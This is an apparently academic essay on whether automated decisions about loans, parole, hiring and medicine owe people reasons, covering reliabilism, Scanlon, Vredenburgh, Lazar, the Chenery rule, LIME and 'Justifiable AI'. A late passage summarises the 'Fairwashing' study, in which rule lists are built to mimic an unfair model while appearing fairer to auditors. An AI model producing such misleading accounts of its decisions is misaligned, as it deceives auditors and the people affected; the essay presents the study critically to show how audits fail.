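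|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 3% |
| 90% | 60% | 7% |
| 99% | 94% | 45% |

At 99% reliability, finding the common flaw barely lowers confidence in a decision. Out of 20,000 decisions, 19,800 are right and 200 are wrong. Questioning reveals the common flaw in 1,980 of the right ones and 120 of the wrong ones, so a decision with that flaw is still about 94% likely to be right. For the rare flaw, the numbers are 99 and 120, and the likelihood drops to about 45%. A decision with a flaw is more likely to be wrong than right only if the ratio of the flaw's frequency in wrong decisions to its frequency in right ones exceeds the initial odds that the decision was right. Those odds are 4 to 1 at 80% reliability and 99 to 1 at 99%.

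A hesitant or incomplete answer could never meet the second standard, since many sound decisions are defended that way. An income figure that is wrong by a factor of ten might meet it. The reliabilist can therefore say that users of a very reliable system aren't owed a good defence of every decision, and that people who overrule it because its defence was clumsy will usually make things worse. A clean defence also adds little, raising confidence from 99% to about 99.6%. Someone who wants reasons can reply that even 99% confidence leaves a decision open to challenge, and that people need enough information to find the rare decisive fault. They don't necessarily need the system to find it for them. The man with the payslip could have spotted the error himself if the bank had shown him the income it had on file.

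The 99% figure also depends on which decisions one counts together, a difficulty for reliabilism that philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 applicants have recently arrived from abroad, and the bank wrongly decides 80 of their applications. It can make another 120 mistakes among everyone else and still be 99% reliable overall. But it is only 60% reliable for the new arrivals, and the common flaw would lower confidence in a decision about one of them to 20%. The narrower group is plainly more relevant to a new arrival, but if the bank keeps narrowing it by age, job and country, the group will soon contain only her, and the bank will have no past decisions from which to measure its reliability.

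### When nobody learns whether the decision was right

The hatchery finds out within a few weeks how good its sexer is. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and by then its model or the economy may have changed. Leonard observes that one can know only in retrospect whether a prediction came true. But if the bank refuses an applicant, it never learns whether she would have repaid. Similarly, a prisoner who is denied parole can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble. If doctors give the premature baby antibiotics and no infection follows, they can't tell whether they prevented one.

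The bank's record is therefore weakest for the applicants most likely to complain, those it rejected. The bank can count defaults only among its borrowers, who all had estimates of 0.20 or less. For applicants with an estimate of 0.27, it has to rely on any loans it made to similar people before it had the model, or assume that a model that works up to 0.20 also works above it.

The bank could test the estimate by lending to some of these applicants anyway. If the estimate is right, about 27% will default, but with 100 loans the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, so the true rate could still be below 20%. With 400 loans, the margin shrinks to a little over four points, which is enough to rule that out. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it should expect to lose about as much on those 400 loans as it earns on 140 repaid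 ones. A hospital or parole board that ran a similar experiment would be risking people's health or safety.

Without such evidence, reliabilists have to use indirect signs, such as careful testing on similar problems and the judgement of experts. These have some value, but people trust them because they have accompanied success in cases where someone could check. Deciding how far to extend that trust to cases nobody can check takes judgement, which needs reasons. Some decisions cannot be checked against any later fact. For example, loan repayments cannot show whether a bank ought to hold a low income against people, so on that question people can only examine the argument.

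Questioning can't fully make up for a missing record, though, because the rates of 60% and 10% in the diagnostic test are themselves a kind of record. To measure them, someone must already know which decisions were wrong. If nobody does, a poor defence may be strong evidence of a bad decision or no evidence at all. The bank could partly solve this by mistyping the income on 200 files, letting the model decide, and counting how often questioners discover the error. This would measure how well questioning catches typing errors, but not how well it catches mistakes that nobody at the bank has thought of.

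## What is owed to the person the decision is about?

Suppose the bank was right to refuse the loan applicant. The estimate was sound, the cut-off was fair, and she would have defaulted. It isn't obvious that the bank owes her an explanation, because an explanation would not have got her the loan, and the loan would only have got her into trouble.

A parole hearing makes a duty to explain more plausible. Suppose a parole board refuses to release a prisoner because a psychiatrist predicts he will reoffend, and the board can show that her predictions are almost always right. Her record is strong evidence, but it does not explain to the prisoner or his family why he would still be dangerous, which they want to know. If she had predicted the opposite and the board had released him, his neighbours would want to know why he was no longer dangerous.

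The example shows that people want more than a good record. But people want many things that nobody owes them, so a duty to give reasons needs a further argument.

### Scanlon, Forst and Habermas

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, he compares the complaints individuals would have if everyone followed it with those they would have under the alternatives.

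A decision can pass this test even if nobody ever tells the person it affects why it is justified. To derive a duty to give reasons, one has to apply the test to a principle that permits silence. If lenders may refuse people without saying why, an applicant can't spot a typing error in her file or find out how to get a loan next year. Requiring reasons would mean the bank had to pay for letters and for staff to answer questions. If that costs little, her complaint is stronger than the bank's and she can reasonably reject the principle that permits silence, but she may not be able to if it costs a great deal. On Scanlon's theory, then, whether there is a duty to explain depends partly on what explaining costs.

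In *The Right to Justification*, the philosopher Rainer Forst argues that people have a basic right not to live under rules or institutions that nobody can justify to them. The justification must be reciprocal, so nobody may claim a privilege that they deny to others. It must also be general, so nobody may ignore the objections of anyone the rule affects. The bank expects the applicant to explain her missed payments, so by Forst's standard it needs a good argument for not explaining its refusal. Forst also thinks people are entitled to demand a justification, which makes the bank's silence harder to defend than it is on Scanlon's theory.

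Jürgen Habermas, under whom Forst studied, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. He doubts that anyone can work out alone what other people would accept, so they need to take part in the argument. He also distinguishes justifying a norm from applying it to a case. Whether lenders may hold a low income against people is a matter for public argument, which even a well-written refusal letter can't settle. If the public accepts the rule, the bank still has to show that the rule fits the applicant's case. She could object, for instance, that payments she missed while in hospital are poor evidence of how she will behave when she is well.

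### Planning and contesting

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and its details were secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses their case to introduce an argument built on Scanlon's test:

1. People cannot realistically avoid some institutions that hold power over them, such as courts, welfare offices and the labour market.
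2. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can speak up for their own interests, plan around the rules, and challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy.
3. People can't do these things without explanations of the rules and the reasons for them.
4. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore people have a right to them.

The argument for explanation applies even when the decision is correct. A refused applicant still needs to know how to improve her chances, and she can't tell that the refusal was correct unless she can check the reasons for it.

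One objection to the third premise is that evidence of wrongdoing might be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't have realized that the score gave them grounds for complaint. They need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant, because they would have to dispute that claim.

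Her demands are fairly modest. To contest a decision, people need the relevant rule and the main normative reasons for it, meaning the considerations that count in its favour. To plan, they need to know what generally causes the results that the rule rewards, such as what helps borrowers to repay. They don't usually need the motivating reasons behind the decision in their own case. She illustrates this with an Australian welfare system, known as Robodebt, that spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a man earned $26,000 in six months of farm work and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would give him an income of $1,000 a fortnight all year, so he would appear to have been overpaid. Once campaigners had published the method, people like him could show that their debts were wrong without knowing how the system had handled their files.

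That worked because the fault was in the general rule. To catch a mistyped income, the man would have needed to see his own figures too.

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, focuses on planning. He imagines GOV-1, a system that selects candidates for every government job on the basis of a questionnaire. It picks better candidates than any team of people or rival system, it is fair, and applicants can ask for a second opinion from a process that doesn't use AI. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers, so a student who hopes to work for the government can't tell whether to aim for high grades, spend a year abroad or stay in the student union. She also can't judge how much time with friends and family she would have to give up for a government career.

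For Vaassen, autonomy is the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals, and people lose some of it when they can't find out what affects life-changing decisions. An opaque system hides this information, so it reduces people's autonomy even if it is accurate and fair. Those who use such a system therefore have a reason to make it more transparent.

To supply this information, an institution has to say which changes to an application would reliably change the outcome. A requirement that nearly everyone must meet is worth knowing, but a pattern that raises one small group's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points is useless. Vaassen thinks investigators could find the useful patterns by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without looking inside the system.

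His argument works best when people have time to act on what they learn. A prisoner can't change his age at his first arrest, but if he knows it counts against him, he can at least stop preparing for an early release. The argument also calls for explanation, not justification. If GOV-1 favoured candidates with short surnames and the government announced this, students could plan around it. But to object that the rule is foolish, they would need the normative reasons that Vredenburgh wants institutions to give.

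### When the right decision depends on the patient

A doctor may be unable to identify the right decision without talking to the patient. Suppose a singer has throat cancer. Surgery offers a 90% chance of surviving five years but will probably ruin her voice, while radiotherapy offers 85% and will probably spare it. A system that maximises survival will recommend surgery. Whether she should accept depends on how much she values her voice, and she can't weigh that against her chance of survival unless someone tells her the benefits and risks of each treatment.

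Berman Chan (2023) argues that doctors endanger this kind of care when they rely on opaque systems. In a passage that Buijsman quotes, Chan says that doctors must be able to explain their diagnoses and recommendations if they are to treat patients well and respect their dignity and autonomy. He argues that patients can share in a decision only if they understand the grounds for it, which a doctor can't supply without following the system's reasoning. He makes exceptions for patients in desperate situations and for systems whose answers the doctor can confirm independently.

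Chan is right that the singer needs an explanation, but it may not need to cover the system's calculations. Patients usually accept a doctor's word about survival rates, and a doctor can compare 90% with 85% without knowing how the system arrived at either figure. The case for explaining the calculations is stronger when the doctor suspects the figures don't apply to this patient.

### Reasons owed to the public

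The arguments so far concern the decision subject, but Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern owe explanations primarily to the political community. Even when the results are good, he says, people who use a computer system to govern others must follow proper procedures and have a right to their power, which in a democracy comes from the public's authorisation. He adds a publicity requirement that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether these conditions are met. They can't do that unless the powerful can explain how they make decisions, so the powerful have a duty to be able to explain.

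Lazar supports the publicity requirement with a story about a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, he cannot prove that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

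Lazar thinks that when an official reaches the right decision in an improper way, the person it is about will often have no valid complaint, but the rest of the community will. The prisoner's neighbours and fellow citizens have a claim to know how the parole board works even if he deserves to stay in prison.

The constable story shows that people must be able to check who is in charge, but it gives less support to the claim that they must be able to check how officials reach decisions. A critic could say that a government that scrupulously follows its own rules is legitimate even if no one can check that it does. Lazar's best reply is that citizens who can't check can't hold the government to its rules, so they depend on its goodwill and are not its equals.

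It is also doubtful that the bank governs the loan applicant. If she can apply to ten lenders that use different models, each has limited power over her. But if they all buy the same credit score, the firm that produces it comes much closer to setting rules for everyone who needs to borrow.

### Consideration as well as explanation

Suppose the bank gives the applicant an excellent explanation, but nobody there asked whether the facts behind her estimate were relevant. David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl would say the bank has still wronged her. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), they argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration, which concern both what they find out about a case and how they act on it. Decision-makers who rely on an opaque system may be unable to fulfil these duties, because they can't tell what its output is based on.

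This explains why a board wrongs a prisoner by deciding his case carelessly, even if he is too ill or discouraged to ask for reasons. The other arguments explain this less well, because he will never use the reasons to plan or appeal. A good letter written afterwards doesn't repair the wrong, just as it wouldn't in the case of the clerk who tossed a coin.

### Would people rather have better decisions?

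A loan applicant might care more about getting the right decision than about hearing the reasons for it. Suppose a bank can choose between an opaque model that wrongly refuses 40 of every thousand applicants and a model it can explain, which wrongly refuses 60. If nobody can successfully appeal against an unexplained refusal, the explainable model leaves fewer people wrongly refused only if the reasons help more than 20 of those 60 people get the decision reversed. If few people appeal, or the bank ignores their appeals, applicants have good reason to prefer the opaque model. Scanlon's theory may well support this preference, since someone wrongly refused a loan has a stronger complaint than someone rightly refused without reasons.

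Lazar replies that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. This argument is persuasive about governments but less so about cancer scans, and he accepts that patients can reasonably prefer an unexplained treatment that works better. He says this is reasonable in medicine because trials can measure the results, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A parole board can't run such a trial, and a lender's interests often conflict with the applicant's, so it is harder to show that the opaque system's decisions are better in these cases.

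Explanations also cost money. Vredenburgh admits that a simple explanation may leave out what matters, while one tailored to each person may cost too much. She proposes that institutions explain their rules in general terms and that people have access to free experts, much as welfare claimants once had caseworkers who could tell them which form they had forgotten to sign. Many laws already require reasons, which she takes as evidence that the cost is tolerable. This is fair evidence about human officials, but a simplified account of a deep network is not cheap if someone has to check its accuracy.

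Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to explanation in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025). According to MINT, a research group both are affiliated with, they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh's position is narrower than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. She exempts low-stakes decisions, and allows vaguer explanations when an institution hands out benefits than when it imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to. She also says that explaining why someone lost their benefits can't overturn the decision unless there is an appeals process.

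People can exploit explanations too. In Vaassen's example, if students learn that GOV-1 rewards membership in a debating club, many will join just for the credit, and membership will become a worse sign of skill in argument. Vredenburgh proposes telling people what causes good results rather than which proxies the system measures. Applicants who learn that missed payments count will try to pay on time, as the bank wants. But if the bank tells them that applications typed in capital letters have a higher default rate, they will change their typing and remain just as likely to default.

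When secrecy is necessary, as in military uses, Lazar suggests explaining the system to elected representatives in private. This protects the public's interest in oversight, but it doesn't help the affected person plan or appeal.

Vaassen also raises a worry, taken from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, that experts who must explain themselves to everyone may start to use only reasons that everyone can follow. For example, a hiring committee might choose a scientist for the number of papers she has published because it can't easily explain to the other candidates why her one strange idea is promising.

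### Lotteries and anonymous marking

Some decisions are fair even though nobody can give the loser a personal reason. If 300 children apply for 100 school places and the school draws lots, there is no reason why one child got in and another did not, because a lottery treats their claims as equal. The school can still justify using a lottery and show that nobody rigged the draw, which leaves parents with no further grounds for complaint.

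Lotteries therefore show that not every high-stakes decision needs a reason specific to the person. The bank still needs one, because its model is supposed to detect differences between people. It gives the applicant 0.27 and someone else 0.10, so she can fairly ask what the difference between them is and why it should matter.

Anonymous marking is different because the examiner does have reasons. He knows nothing about the student, but he can point to the error in her proof. The practice shows that fair consideration can mean deliberately ignoring most facts about a person. The bank can treat the loan applicant properly without knowing her as an individual, provided the facts it uses are relevant and correct.

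### Who has to answer?

The duty to give the applicant reasons falls on the bank, not on its model. The bank chose to use the model and set the cut-off at 0.20. It keeps the profits, and it can apologise, pay compensation or change its policy. Vredenburgh places the duty on decision-makers in institutions, Lazar on those who hold power, and Chan on the doctor. Lazar also wants explanations to show which people contributed to a decision, because people can easily hide behind a complex system.

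None of these arguments requires the machine to answer questions. Vaassen's applicants could learn what they need from a table compiled by an independent tester, and Vredenburgh's could learn it from a caseworker. Lazar's citizens mostly need to know about rules, data and responsibilities, which people can describe without a technical account of the network. The argument from consideration demands the most of the technology, since the decision-maker has to understand what an output is based on before she uses it. For that she needs a system she can investigate, but it doesn't have to be able to justify its outputs in conversation.

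An institution can sometimes meet its duty by keeping the machine out of decisions that people will want to contest. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score highly. An employee examines the rest without the software's help, so someone can explain every refusal. If the bank copied this, a loan officer would decide the applicant's case on the file alone and give her own reasons. If the bank instead lets the model refuse people and nobody there can find out why, it still owes them reasons, but it has chosen a process that prevents it from giving any.

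## Must the reasons given be the ones that produced the decision?

Suppose the bank still employed loan officers, and one of them refused the applicant because he disliked her neighborhood. When his manager asks why, he cites her missed payments. They are on her record and are a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, but they had nothing to do with his decision.

The missed payments are a normative reason for the refusal, because they count in its favour whether or not anybody noticed them. The officer's dislike of the district is his motivating reason, the consideration that moved him. Often one fact is both, as the missed payments would have been if he had refused her because of them. A motivating reason can also be false. If an officer refuses an applicant because he misread an income of £3,100 as £310, his reason is a low income that the applicant doesn't have, so it can't count in favour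 of the refusal.

A model has no dislikes, so it has no motivating reasons in the everyday sense. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the term more loosely for the information that helped determine a system's output. In that sense, the applicant's low income and missed payments were the bank's model's motivating reasons for the refusal. Whether they were also normative reasons depends on facts about borrowers and on what is fair, which nobody can learn from the model alone.

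Some people think an explanation must disclose what produced the decision, while others think a sound case for the decision is enough, whether or not the decision was based on it.

### Why the true reasons might matter

Baum and colleagues ask whether anyone can fairly hold a person who has to act on a system's advice responsible for the result. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager who places a black woman called April among his top three candidates for a job. The company's software, which a trustworthy watchdog has accredited, leaves her out. April has excellent grades from Yale, relevant experience and a useful foreign language, which give Herbert good but not conclusive reasons for his choice. The software may be biased against her, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either choice will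 be arbitrary. If he follows biased advice, he will discriminate against April without being able to know it.

If Herbert knew the software's reasons, he could find out whether its assessment differs from his on a fact, such as how much experience April has, or on how much that fact should count. A counterfactual might not tell him enough. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert learns only that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. The software might have given her no credit for her degree because of the bribe, or it might have counted the bribe against her as a sign of bad character. Herbert could accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

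A loan officer who reviews the model's refusals is in the same position. If she learns that the missed payments weighed heavily, she can ask whether the model had any record of the applicant's stay in hospital. A well-argued letter in favour of refusal would not help her do that. Baum and colleagues concede that the problem is milder when one side has a clearly better track record, but note that track records can be hard to establish in tasks like hiring.

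The true reasons are hard to obtain. Baum and colleagues suggest approximating an opaque system with a simpler one that behaves similarly for similar inputs, and they mention LIME, a widely used method, as a starting point. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call the results "fool's gold". LIME takes a decision about one person and fits a simple formula around it, in which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The formula may be accurate for that person but wrong for others.

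The invented bank's four estimates show this. To fit the refused applicant, a formula would have to subtract 0.11 for a clean payment record and 0.09 for an ordinary income. It would then give 0.07 for someone with both advantages, whereas the model gives 0.10. The error is harmless here because both figures are well below the cut-off. It matters in Babic and Cohen's example of an imaginary law school's admissions network, where the formula implies that an applicant with a near-perfect test score needs a grade average of only about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4.

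Babic and Cohen compare such methods to a court clerk answering a prisoner who asks why the judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was refused because he doesn't have one. The pattern is real, but other patterns would have fitted the decisions just as well, and the prisoner may now spend a year studying for a diploma that the judge never thought about.

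Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar whose view Babic and Cohen discuss, thinks a bank with an opaque model may give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that is consistent with the data, such as a low credit score. Babic and Cohen reply that people use reasons to predict what will happen next time, and only the reasons that produced the decision are reliable for that. They admit that courts accept a judge's stated reasons without asking what moved her, but they regard this as a concession to human limits, since even the judge may not know. Engineers can avoid the problem by building a model simple enough to read. One such model, with three rules, matched the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending, on records from a Florida county.

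For medical images or genetic data, there may be no simple model as accurate as an opaque one. Babic and Cohen therefore wouldn't ban opaque models, but they would make simple ones the default. In criminal justice and organ allocation, they would give up some accuracy for a simple model. This policy seems sensible, but it leaves open what people should demand when an opaque model is clearly better.

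### What American courts expect of agencies

The source of a decision's reasons also matters in American administrative law. The leading case began in the late 1930s, when the managers of a utility company, Federal Water Service, bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders stock in the new company but gave the managers only their money back, with 4% interest. It accepted that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price, but said it was treating them differently because courts had long forbidden people in their position to trade.

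In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the courts had done no such thing. The SEC then offered a different argument, based on its own experience of how managers can control the timing of a reorganisation. This argument may have been better, but the Court would not uphold the order on it, holding that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

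Courts don't apply this rule to everyone. An appeal court upholds a lower court's ruling if the result is right, even if the lower court gave the wrong reason. The Supreme Court also regularly upholds federal laws on grounds other than those Congress stated, as Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*. Agencies are different because Congress has entrusted certain judgements to them alone, and a court that supplied a better reason would be making the judgement in the agency's place. Similarly, if the bank's lawyers, or a chatbot, later find a good ground for refusing the applicant, they show that a lender could have refused her on that ground, but not that anyone responsible for the bank's lending decided to.

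The SEC reconsidered, gave new reasons and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947. The SEC had now given a reason that other companies could hold it to, though the managers may have felt that they had gained little.

The Chenery rule holds an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, whether or not those reasons produced the decision. Courts normally don't look for hidden motives, and they don't reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal records showed that he had started work on the question about a week after taking office,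 and that his staff had gone from department to department looking for one that would request the data. His policy director considered it his job to "find the best rationale". The Court concluded that the stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back to the department, without holding that the decision itself was invalid.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and he feared endless accusations of bad motives. Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, likewise argues that a sufficiently reasonable justification should stand even if it is a pretext. Thomas's worry about litigation is fair, but if an agency can choose its reasons after the decision, the duty to give them does very little to constrain the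 decision.

### The case for a sound justification

Finding the best rationale afterwards is what some philosophers want a machine to do. They imagine a system called Justifiable AI, which has two parts. An opaque model makes a recommendation, and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument need not resemble the way the first model reached its answer. A human expert reads it and decides whether to accept the advice. (A language model that explains its own answer may be doing something similar, since its account need not match what produced the answer.)

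In their main example, Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but the nausea and mouth ulcers they cause would stop him enjoying food. Dave comes from a culture built around shared meals and would see little point in living without them, though he hasn't connected this with his choice of treatment. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. The system recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than longer life, and one factor in this is Dave's ethnicity.

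If Susan learns only how the system reached its answer, she finds out that it used her patient's ethnicity. This sounds like discrimination, and she might reject good advice because of it. If she reads an argument about what food means to Dave, she sees what she had overlooked. Advocates of Justifiable AI think most cases are like this. A model usually works with proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for the ones that make a decision right. An accurate account of its workings therefore tends to list proxies, and the reader still has to work out what they stand for.

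The example is persuasive about what Susan needs if the recommendation is right. But suppose Dave belongs to the same ethnic group and doesn't care much about food. The system might well make the same recommendation, and the second model could write the same moving argument about shared meals. Susan would then benefit most from learning that ethnicity influenced the recommendation, because that would prompt her to ask Dave whether the assumption fits him. She doesn't know beforehand whether the recommendation is right, so both kinds of reason are useful to her.

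A proxy can also be inaccurate for a whole group of patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more, and did not use race as an input. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score for automatic entry to the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

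Both sides can learn something from this study. The researchers discovered the bias by comparing the software's scores with health records, not by tracing how it calculated them. Its predictions of cost were accurate, and a description of the software could not have settled whether extra care should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most. But knowing that the software was predicting cost allowed the researchers to explain the disparity and suggested a remedy. When they and the manufacturer tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%. A system that wrote justifications could have produced a good one for each patient it selected, since many of them were seriously ill, but people reading those justifications would not have seen the sicker patients who had been left out.

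Babic and Cohen have themselves moved towards justification. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people can trust a reliable model without understanding it if there is an acceptable ethical case for the benefits and harms of using it. They now cite as a good example the appeal judge, who reviews a trial judge's reasons without asking what actually led the trial judge to her decision. They still prefer simple models where these work. Unlike the advocates of Justifiable AI, they want people to do the justifying, because they doubt that a machine can settle which values should come first.

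Babic and colleagues give the example of a queue of 100 patients for donated kidneys. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to black patients in their twenties who are in good health. It is hard to think of a good justification for this order, and one can see the problem without looking inside the model. Babic and colleagues then consider whether the order might be acceptable if it had come from a random draw. That would depend on whether there had really been a draw. A random draw would put all the white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so in this case one can safely rule it out. If the imbalance were milder, one would have to know how the queue was actually produced. Some justifications are therefore claims about how the decision came about, and they fail if those claims are false.

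### Two cut-offs for the same loan

Advocates of Justifiable AI themselves raise a harder case for the justification view. Sam, who is black and has a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The system recommends refusal, and its justification is that his score is below 720 and his income falls within a certain bracket. White applicants in similar circumstances are typically refused only if their scores are below about 660. Either cut-off would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, since banks can differ in how much risk they accept. The banker sees one file at a time, finds a reasonable justification in each, and never notices the two standards. Babic and Cohen had earlier described a judge who gives black defendants longer sentences for showing no remorse but never holds this against white ones.

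The advocates of Justifiable AI agree that Sam's treatment is unfair, but they deny that opening up the model is the remedy. In a society with a history of racial injustice, they argue, race will help to predict default even after a lender has allowed for income, education and everything else it can measure. An accurate model will therefore tend to use race, or something that correlates with it, such as an address. They think this does not by itself make the procedure unfair, so finding race among a model's inputs would not settle whether it is unfair. Whether a lender may lawfully use such a model is a separate question. They propose regular audits to check that the justifications for many decisions are consistent with one another. People usually check human officials in the same way, because nobody can read the officials' minds.

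An audit of this kind would expose Sam's bank. Among applicants scoring between 660 and 720, the auditor would find black applicants who were refused and white applicants who were given loans. She would also discover that the bank gave Sam an untrue reason, because telling him that his score was below its cut-off of 720 implied that it refused other people below 720 too. So even those who think a justification is enough need it to describe accurately how the bank treats people, though not how the network calculates. This standard seems right for Sam, who could then rely on what the bank told him when he next applied.

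The advocates of Justifiable AI test their view with an applicant called Shyam. The stated cut-off is 700 for everyone, but the model applies an undisclosed cut-off of 710 to Indian applicants. No Indian applicant happens to score between the two. The advocates conclude that the lending is fair, because the banker applies 700 consistently and would notice if the model's recommendation for an Indian applicant with 705 didn't fit the rule. This is plausible if she actually checks. But the invented bank's refusals are fully automated, so that applicant would simply be refused. When no person reviews the model's decisions, the reasons given have to match the model's own behaviour, including in cases that haven't come up yet.

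Audits can also fail if the bank controls what the auditor sees. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could produce a flattering account of an unfair model. They trained opaque models on two well-known datasets, one on income and the other on reoffending. They then used a program to search for short lists of if-then rules that matched most of a model's outputs but treated demographic groups more equally. The program found lists that closely imitated the models but looked considerably fairer.

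A rule can seem to summarize a bank's decisions faithfully while hiding most of a racial gap in them. Suppose a bank receives 500 applications from black people and 500 from white people, and refuses 200 of the first group and 100 of the second. The refusal rates are 40% and 20%. The bank then shows an auditor a simple rule that would have accepted 40 of the black applicants it refused and refused 40 of the white applicants it accepted. The rule agrees with 92% of the bank's decisions, but its refusal rates are 32% and 28%. The 8% of cases where it disagrees are enough to shrink the gap from 20 percentage points to 4. An auditor therefore needs the bank's actual decisions, and preferably the chance to submit test applications. She also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, which the bank may not have recorded.

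### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a good argument is equally acceptable whether a person or an opaque neural network found it. Srinivasa Ramanujan credited a goddess with some of his formulas, and mathematicians accept the ones that somebody has proved. Computers can now do much of the checking. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The part of the program that accepts or rejects the proof is small enough for experts to examine closely.

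Checking a proof by computer can give more certainty than human readers can. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write out the whole proof in a form computers could check. A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, but she no longer has to trust Hales or his referees.

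Parts of some decisions about people are like this. If the law sets a benefit by formula, a claimant can recalculate the payment from her income and the published rules, and it doesn't matter how the office's software arrived at the figure. Likewise, the loan applicant can confirm that 0.27 is above 0.20.

The rest of the refusal is unlike a proof because its premises are claims about the world, such as the applicant's income, and a flawless argument from a mistyped figure can still lead to the wrong answer. There is also no agreed formal statement of what makes a refusal fair, so it is unclear what the bank would have to prove. Finally, new facts can weaken the bank's case, which cannot happen to a valid proof. If the bank learns that the applicant was in hospital when she missed her payments, it has less reason to refuse her.

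## Do people meet the standard themselves?

The loan officer who disliked the applicant's neighbourhood knew why he had refused her, but an honest officer may not know his own reasons. He might cite her missed payments in good faith when he was really put off by her crumpled coat. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) quotes a researcher who thinks that much of a human lending decision depends on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant. The paper finds similar problems in court, where appeal judges are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of which witness to believe because, unlike the trial judge, they did not see the witness.

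Zerilli and colleagues argue that it is a double standard to insist on seeing the inner workings of a deep network, because nobody asks this of a judge or a loan officer. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks their argument into two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human deciders, and that if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

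Zerilli and colleagues still think people should have a right to an explanation. They take their answer to what kind from Daniel Dennett, although he wanted machines to explain themselves better than people do. Dennett distinguished three ways to explain what something does. One can explain a chess computer's move by the physics of its chips, by the design of its program, or by treating it as a rational player that wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. He called the last the intentional stance, and people take it towards one another all the time. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, her friends are satisfied to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, and they don't ask what her neurons were doing.

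Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI decisions should stay at this everyday level. A system could report how much each factor counted, or what would have changed the result. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. By this standard, the bank could satisfy the loan applicant by naming her missed payments and low income. Zerilli and colleagues criticise the House of Lords committee for being willing to accept less accurate systems so that people can inspect them, in fields where human decision-makers are just as hard to inspect.

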